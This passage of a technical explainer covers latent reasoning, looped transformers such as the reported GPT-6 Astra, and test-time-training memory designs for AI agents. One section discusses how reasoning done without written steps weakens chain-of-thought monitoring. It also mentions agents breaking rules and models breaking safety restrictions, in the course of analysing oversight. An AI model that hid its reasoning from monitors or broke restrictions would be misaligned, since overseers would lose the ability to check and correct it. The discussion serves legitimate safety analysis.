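However, the tests allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model. On the AIME 2024 competition, RLTT doubled GRPO's score from 16.7% to 33.3%, or from five problems to ten. But Zhu and colleagues had measured 64.7% for the same model before any of this training. The settings differed in several ways, but many answers probably failed because they reached the token limit. RLTT makes answers shorter, so more of them finish within the limit. Williams and Tureci found that RLTT still beat GRPO on another mathematics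 test with a limit of 4,096 tokens, but that is also tight. The results are good evidence that RLTT lets a model reason in fewer tokens, but weaker evidence that it lets a model solve harder problems.

RLTT also uses more memory, because it has to keep the predictions from every loop. Williams and Tureci had to halve the number of tokens they processed at once on each chip. The extra memory would be a bigger problem for agents, whose attempts can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

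### What an agent would gain

Each of the booking agent's fifty calls added about 1,000 tokens. Suppose 400 of those were reasoning. If loops could replace all the written reasoning, the last prompt would shrink from 50,000 tokens to 30,000. The rest would stay because the agent would still have to write its tool requests and read the results.

The actual reduction in computation could be much smaller. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) gives an example in which a model takes one latent step and then writes 28 tokens, including three steps of calculation. Counting only the latent step would greatly understate the computation used to produce the answer.

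Tool results often fill more of the context than reasoning does. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* compresses each result into a few latent tokens, using a compressor trained to preserve what the agent needs to choose its next action. This could save a lot of space, but like compaction, it might drop a detail that matters only thirty calls later.

Loops can also make the remaining context take more memory to store. Ouro normally keeps a separate KV cache for each of its four loops. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last loop's cache while the model was writing caused almost no loss of accuracy on school mathematics, but sharing caches while it was reading the prompt lowered accuracy by more than ten points. An agent keeps switching between writing and reading new tool results, so it might not get the full memory saving.

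Written reasoning also gives the agent a record of its work. If it writes at call thirty that the tests need a fresh database, it can reread that sentence at call forty-five or save it as a note that a different model could also use. A latent thought is a list of numbers that probably only the same model can use. A looped agent might work out the database problem sooner, but its weights stay frozen, so it would still have to write the lesson down for the next task.

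## What happened when recurrent depth reached a leading model?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is probably a looped transformer. It still writes a chain of thought, but without one it can solve much harder problems than earlier OpenAI models could. OpenAI finds its reasoning harder to monitor. Outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from the loops, because OpenAI also changed how it trained the model.

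### What OpenAI has said

On 1 September, shortly before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra would also make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and named the technique as recurrent depth. Researchers use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that stays in a form people can't read.

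OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI answered further questions by pointing to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka still treats the architecture as unconfirmed, though "highly likely", and points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

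### How many loops a factor of two allows

Depth here means the longest chain of operations between one token and the next. OpenAI hasn't published the number of layers in either model, but suppose GPT-4 had 100. Astra could then run up to 200 layers in sequence, counting a layer again each time the model reuses it. The number of loops this allows depends on how many layers Astra has and how many of them are inside the loop:

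| Astra's layers | Layers inside the loop | Most passes through the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 50 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 7 |

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis posted the day after the report, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming a single pass through it is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Dozens of loops would fit only if the repeated block were very small.

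Pachocki's statement describes how OpenAI runs Astra now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He wanted to know whether more loops would make Astra better, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design makes much deeper models a natural next step.

Published research gives some reason to doubt that the number of loops can usefully go very high. The 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues trained in 2025 used 32 loops on average, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. The analyst took these figures from a literature survey compiled by an AI model and hadn't read most of the papers. These models are also all small, so the best number of loops for a model like Astra could be quite different.

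### A looped model that anyone can inspect

Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, shows that a modest loop changes little. According to Raschka, it runs its whole stack of 22 transformer blocks, or layers, twice. Every token therefore passes through 44 blocks, although the model stores weights for only 22. After the second pass, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, like any other transformer.

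Suppose a coding agent writes 20 tokens to explain why a test failed. An ordinary model with 22 blocks would run 440 blocks to write them, and Nanbeige would run 880. A person could read all 20 tokens in either case. The loop adds computation before each token, but as Raschka says, it doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning.

As in other basic looped models, the second pass nearly doubles the computation and needs its own KV cache. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved the cache's memory use but made the model worse. They found that a third pass helped only slightly and made training slower and less stable. They also found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting an already trained model into a looped one.

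With only two to four passes, looping raises the limit on depth that Rohan Anil complains about but doesn't remove it.

### What Astra can do without writing

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of problems that it had to answer without writing any reasoning first. "No-CoT" means without chain of thought. The problems came from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, which had tested GPT-5.5 in a similar way. Some of the results were:

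| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with coloured grids | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Extra depth should help with the look-ups, since each one depends on the previous answer. Sudoku usually requires trying a number, finding a contradiction and going back, and a few more layers may not be enough for that.

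The researchers also estimated Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. *Think Fast* had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

This estimate is much less reliable than the table. Astra got at least 98% on ten sets, so the problems were too easy to show where it starts to fail, and the usual calculation gave an implausible two and a half hours. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, they got 9 minutes. They think the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes using only mathematics problems.

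The comparison between the models is also imperfect. The researchers gave Astra a different prompt, which helped it answer immediately, and asked it each question once instead of eight times. They also compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the improvement may have come before Astra.

In another test, the researchers added counting tokens to the end of each question. With 500 of them, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The tokens contained no reasoning, but each one gave the model another position at which to calculate, much like the blank positions in LOTUS.

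### Did the loops cause it?

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that *Think Fast* found open models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double their time horizon without written reasoning. As a rough check, twice as many layers would mean about 2.6 doublings of the horizon, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is roughly 2. The horizon would grow about sixfold, from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to 18, which is close to the estimate for Astra.

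So doubling the depth may matter more than it sounds, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Deeper open models also tend to be larger and better trained, and reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Pachocki also compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not GPT-5.5's.

Training probably deserves much of the credit. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Raschka also thinks better training and data explain most of Astra's success. He cites *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same computation per token, total parameters and KV cache. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. Kahn mentions studies with savings of 50% to 90%, but *SMELT* is a better guide to what looping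 adds because it holds so much else equal. The savings in *SMELT* are useful but wouldn't explain a jump from 28% to 92% on visual puzzles. However, *SMELT* measures text prediction, and looping may help much more with problems that take several steps.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes more systematically. It found that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the network before later training, has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without written steps. In September, Pachocki had said that written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki co-wrote the November study, and its findings are compatible with his earlier statement, since better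 pretraining could drive the trend while looping adds to it.

If better text prediction fully explained how well Astra does without writing out its reasoning, its scores should be close to what its perplexity predicts. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) tested this in December. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of that post, reports that Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. For example, if earlier models typically missed the trend line by 3 percentage points, 6.6 standard deviations would put Astra about 20 points above it.

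Astra looks much more ordinary in OpenAI's own analysis because OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the trend line, and an unusual model pulls the line towards itself. draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, which is the better way to test whether Astra broke with the trend.

Even so, this can't show that looping was responsible. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its perplexity, as it did when o3 overtook GPT-4o, and Astra may have had more or better reinforcement learning. The trend may also bend at perplexities lower than any earlier model reached. GPT-6.2 Astra adds less evidence than it seems to, because it comes from the same family and probably shares most of the same changes. The test could also understate the effect of looping, because any help the loops gave the base model in predicting text is already included in the perplexity, and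 only the rest of their benefit shows up as distance from the line.

OpenAI could settle the question by training two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop. It hasn't published such a comparison.

### The cost of writing less

Suppose the booking agent changes a function at call twenty and breaks two tests. If it first wrote that it was changing the function to handle time zones and expected two old tests to fail, an engineer can see what it was trying to do. If it reasoned internally and wrote only the new code, the engineer has to guess. Without written reasoning, a developer also has to guess whether an agent broke a rule by mistake or on purpose.

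*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that transformers offered some protection here because any long enough series of reasoning steps had to pass through the written text. A deeper network can take more steps before it has to write. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, which suggests that shorter ones are harder to monitor even if they are just as honest.

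When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor in its standard tests than that of earlier models. Raschka notes that this decline mostly accompanied shorter, less informative reasoning, which doesn't show that looping caused it. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, though, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Some safety researchers reacted to the first reports with alarm. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about what would follow Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might", and asked for an industry standard.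 Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

Raschka replies that any more capable model does more of its reasoning internally instead of in text, much as a good student needs less scratch paper in an exam. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet few people object to Sol for writing less. A model that runs 32 layers twice also has no more steps for silent reasoning than one that runs 64 layers once.

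This is a good argument against singling out looping, but it isn't very reassuring. If better pretraining has the same effect, written reasoning will become less informative even if nobody builds another looped model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a wider decline, with several of the properties that make models monitorable weakening.

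Loops also differ from layers in a way that supports Greenblatt's worry about the dial. Making an ordinary model deeper means training a new one, which is slow and expensive. A developer might instead train a looped model cheaply with few loops and add more later. Ouro got worse when its developers added loops after training, but the model that Geiping and colleagues trained with varying numbers of loops could make use of extra ones.

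It is also unclear how much depth would be too much. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without putting the result into words. By Roger's count, GPT-3 performs about 400 per pass, so it could loop 250 times within that limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every addition and multiplication, and at their figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the limit would allow only eight passes. Geoffrey Irving has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such limits and reports that they think a limit on depth helps only if it is very low.

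Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. This training helped in all three cases where earlier training had made a model's reasoning less monitorable, but the researchers had set up those cases for the experiment. It also made other models' reasoning more relevant to their answers. Astra may write less only because it needs fewer written steps, and making it write more could use up some of the tokens its extra depth saves.

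## Can designs that change their own weights while running close the gap?

These designs haven't closed the gap so far. Latent reasoning leaves an agent's weights frozen, but several other designs let some of the weights, called fast weights, change as the model reads. Fast weights have helped small models remember long texts, but most designs reset them when the text ends, and there is much less evidence that they can teach a model a lasting skill.

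### One update, step by step

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with fast weights, which change while the network runs. The state matrix in linear attention is a simple modern version. A test-time training layer usually replaces this matrix with a small neural network, which it trains on the text it is reading. What the network learns is the layer's memory. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) contrasts these fast weights with the model's slow weights, which stay fixed after ordinary training.

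The best-known update rule comes from *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a design that Google researchers first released in December 2024. The model computes a key k and a value v for each token, as attention does. The memory M tries to predict the value from the key, and its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, also serves as a measure of surprise, since a badly predicted value usually produces a large gradient. The model then calculates

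Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ controls how far a surprise moves the weights, α controls how much of the old memory decays, and η controls how much surprise carries over from earlier tokens. This carryover lets the memory also store what follows a surprising token. For example, an error message might surprise a coding agent, while the next line, which names the cause, is easy to predict but just as important.

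Suppose the memory is a single weight w that stores the hour at which an appointment starts, and the key is 1. The weight is 9 when the text moves the appointment to 14:00. The gradient is 2(9 − 14) = −10. With θ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and no earlier surprise, S is 1 and the new weight is 0.99 × 9 + 1 = 9.91. If the text repeats the new time and η is 0.8, the weight rises to 11.43, and after a third mention it reaches 13.12. The delta rule at full strength would have set the weight to 14 after the first mention.

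During training, the model learns how to make these updates. Its slow weights produce the keys and values and set α, η and θ for each token. The memory updates itself on every training text, and an outer training loop adjusts the slow weights so that those updates help the model predict the text.

### Titans and an independent test

Titans combines this memory with attention that covers only a limited stretch of text. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements. In the first, the model retrieves related material from the memory before it processes each segment, and attention determines whether the model uses it. The second runs the memory and attention side by side and blends their outputs. The third passes the text through the memory and then through attention, and it did slightly worse than the other two.

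The largest models had 760 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. On language and common-sense tests, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention. In one test that required finding a detail in about 16,000 tokens, the best version scored 95.2%, while DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and an earlier test-time training layer all scored zero. That test did not include a transformer with full attention, which would have been the most important comparison.

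The memory scored 92.7% on long texts when tested without attention. Replacing its small network with a single matrix lowered the score to 85.3%, and removing the decay lowered it to 85.6%. Deeper memories predicted text better but trained more slowly.

In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from the paper's description before Google had released its code, so they had to guess several details, such as the number of attention heads. Their version slightly beat a similar transformer on one of two measures of how well it filled in missing words, but lost to an established model at recommending films. The memory helped on both tasks. Without it, a score for how highly the system ranked the right film fell from 0.44 to 0.34.

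This supports the basic idea but isn't a full replication. The models were small and read at most 512 tokens at a time, whereas Google's main claim was about very long texts. Di Nepi and colleagues blame much of the weak performance on cutting the text into short chunks, which their hardware forced them to do.

### What should the memory learn?

Predicting values from keys is only a stand-in for what the model really has to do, which is predict the next token. A memory can even be too good at it, as McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026) show in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*. A layer normally makes the key and value by multiplying the same token vector x by two fixed matrices:

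k = Ax and v = Bx

If A is invertible, then x = A⁻¹k, and therefore

v = BA⁻¹k

The single matrix BA⁻¹ maps every key to the right value, whatever the text is. A memory that learned this matrix would make no errors but would contain nothing about the user's appointment. Real layers usually avoid this because they split the memory into smaller heads that can't represent the whole matrix. Still, the proof shows that a lower error doesn't always mean a more useful memory.

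Several 2026 papers therefore change what the memory learns from. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains the memory to predict the model's internal vector at the next position. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps the update rule but adds questions about the text to the later stages of training, so the slow weights learn to store what the model will need.

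The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, after earlier training that prepared its weights for this. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. It also predicted text better than full attention and kept that advantage as the context grew. The prediction result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the model recalls exact details.

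### Parts that change at different speeds

An ordinary transformer has two extremes of memory. Attention takes in every new token immediately, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, fill in the range between them with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. A block with interval C collects gradients over C tokens and then changes its weights once:

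new weights = old weights − sum of (learning rate × gradient) over the last C tokens

Suppose three blocks update every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Over a text of 8,192 tokens, they update 16 times, 4 times and once. The fast block adapts quickly but also overwrites its contents quickly. A slower block may still hold what the fast one has lost, and the researchers argue that this knowledge can then return to the fast block.

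Their model, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans in which the parts that produce the keys, values, learning rate and decay also change during use. Hope has no attention over earlier tokens. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps full attention and adds only the chain.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Transformer | Hope | Hope-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and common-sense tests, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.4 | 58.0 | Not reported |
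| Finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding a long random code in 16,000 tokens | 40.8 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Finding the right line among many similar ones, 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 14.8 | 60.8 |

Hope did better than the transformer on general questions but far worse when it had to pick one entry out of many similar ones. Hope-Attention did about as well as the transformer on the two harder searches, so restoring attention fixed the problem.

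The different speeds also explain only a little of Hope's lead on general questions. Hope's average was 4.7 points above the transformer's, and it fell by only 0.8 points when Behrouz and colleagues removed the chain of blocks. Most of the lead probably came from the improved version of Titans. That part updates non-linearly, so Hope can also follow changes that an ordinary transformer can't follow in a single pass. Hope scored 100% on all six formal-language tasks in the paper, including parity, while the transformer failed three.

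Hope's most impressive result on long texts was on BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a long document. Hope still did well at 10 million tokens, while large models such as GPT-4 failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. But the researchers had fine-tuned Hope, and not the large models, for this test. They say that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning.

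### A new part or a new network?

Most of these designs add something to a transformer or change when its weights update. But *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) criticizes researchers for often building test-time training layers to replace attention instead of working with it. Its method updates feed-forward weights that the model already has. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) shares one memory among several layers, which improved text prediction without a larger state.

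| Design | What changes during use | What happens to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | A separate memory network | It usually stays, but covers a limited stretch of text |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | Some existing feed-forward weights | It stays |
| Hope | The memory, the parts that feed it, and the feed-forward blocks | The memory replaces it |
| Hope-Attention | The feed-forward blocks | Full attention stays |
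| BDH | Connections between artificial neurons | A memory of fixed size replaces it |

Pathway's BDH ("Dragon Hatchling") uses a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two artificial neurons when they are active together. McDermott and colleagues also describe the plain addition in linear attention as Hebbian, so BDH's mechanism is related to one found in recent transformers.

In the 2025 paper that introduced BDH, Pathway reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on language modelling and translation. These results show that BDH can learn language, but they don't show continual learning, which Pathway would have to test by giving the model a series of tasks and measuring what it retained.

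### Remembering a text or gaining a skill

An agent with Titans could remember on Monday afternoon what it had discovered about a company's tests that morning, even if attention no longer reached that far back. But on Friday it would normally start with a fresh memory. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the Titans approach further, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically no lasting learning or skill carries over once the memory is cleared.

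A developer could save the fast weights and reload them days later, but that might not work well, because training prepared the slow weights to use a memory of one text, not of many unrelated jobs. In a related experiment, Di Nepi's team froze everything in their Titans model except the memory, which they let learn from a large set of news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training made it slightly worse. They suspect that the frozen parts couldn't use what the memory had learned. The model was tiny, so a larger one might behave differently.

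The best evidence that these designs can learn something like a skill comes from the Nested Learning paper. Nested Learning modified existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters so that their feed-forward blocks updated at different speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In one task, a model had to learn to translate two languages that were new to it, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A Llama model using ordinary in-context learning could learn either language alone, but lost most of the improvement when it had to learn both. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory kept nearly all of the improvement.

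The converted models also beat three other methods at sorting customer queries and encyclopedia entries into categories that arrived over time. One of those methods was ordinary in-context learning after the same additional training, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. But the researchers prepared the material and decided what the model should learn. They didn't test whether an agent could get better at a job by doing it.

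The continual-learning researcher Bing Liu similarly objects in Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that the researchers are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to supply neatly packaged data, and a model with several learning systems running at once can be hard to control because it's difficult to tell which one caused a mistake. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope seemed far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks.

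Liu is a little harsh, since a model needs to forget less to learn one language after another. But the lead author, Ali Behrouz, doesn't claim much more. When an investor asked how far the work went towards continual learning, Behrouz said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". According to the paper, catastrophic forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget some things to make room for others. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more optimistic and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

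In a follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue that Hope only postpones forgetting. It strengthens whatever the model keeps recalling and never connects new knowledge with the model's other knowledge. They therefore let the model "sleep" between periods of use. During sleep, the model unlocks some unused parameters in a slow block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. It then "dreams" by writing its own training examples and learning from the most useful ones.

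The dreaming builds on SEAL, the system in which a model writes its own lessons, so the researchers repeated SEAL's test of answering questions about passages without seeing them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
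| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the benefit, and an ordinary transformer can do it too. The extra levels of memory added only 0.8 and 1.9 points, so the result is weak support for a new architecture. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO, but solving mathematics problems with known answers is very different from doing a week of ordinary work.

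### Does a lifetime of experience have to go into weights?

McDermott's team thinks it does. Their argument starts with agents that run for months or years on fixed hardware and eventually run out of memory for the growing KV cache. At the 144 KiB per token that Raschka calculated for Qwen3 8B, an agent that read a million tokens a day would fill about 54 terabytes in a year, and the model would have to compare each new token with up to 365 million earlier ones.

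Throwing away less important tokens doesn't solve this, because a task may depend on all of them. The paper gives this example:

x ← 5, y ← x + 5, x ← 3, z ← y + x

The correct value of z is 13. A model that had dropped the third instruction would still use x = 5 and answer 15. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the model has to merge its whole past into a fixed-size memory, and they think gradient updates to a small neural network are the most promising way to do it.

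The example shows that an agent must track the current state, but not that it must do so in its weights. A file that said "x = 3, y = 10" would work just as well. The paper defines the problem as learning without unlimited external storage, which rules out this solution. But an agent needs little storage if it keeps the text instead of the cache. At about four bytes per token, a year of reading at the same rate would take about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

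The authors have a better argument against relying on notes and retrieval alone. An agent can't reread a lifetime of notes every time it acts, and storing a record of events doesn't turn them into general knowledge. Both points are true, but the agent could search for the few notes it needs, and a note can hold a general lesson, as in *ContinualSkillBench*. The weaknesses of search and written notes are good reasons to want fast weights too, and the authors would use both, but they don't show that a transformer with frozen weights and a good system for storing and finding notes must fail.

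A memory of fixed size also has to lose some information over an agent's lifetime. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* proposes reducing this loss by making the most important parts of the memory harder to change. McDermott and colleagues agree that current versions hold too little or take too much computation to update. They suggest rehearsing stored examples, as developers already do when training ordinary weights.

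Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, often with university budgets. But Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the simpler matrix form of fast weights in most of its layers, so that form has already scaled up as a way to handle long texts. It's still unclear whether the more elaborate memories would also scale, or whether anything they learned would be worth keeping after the session ends.
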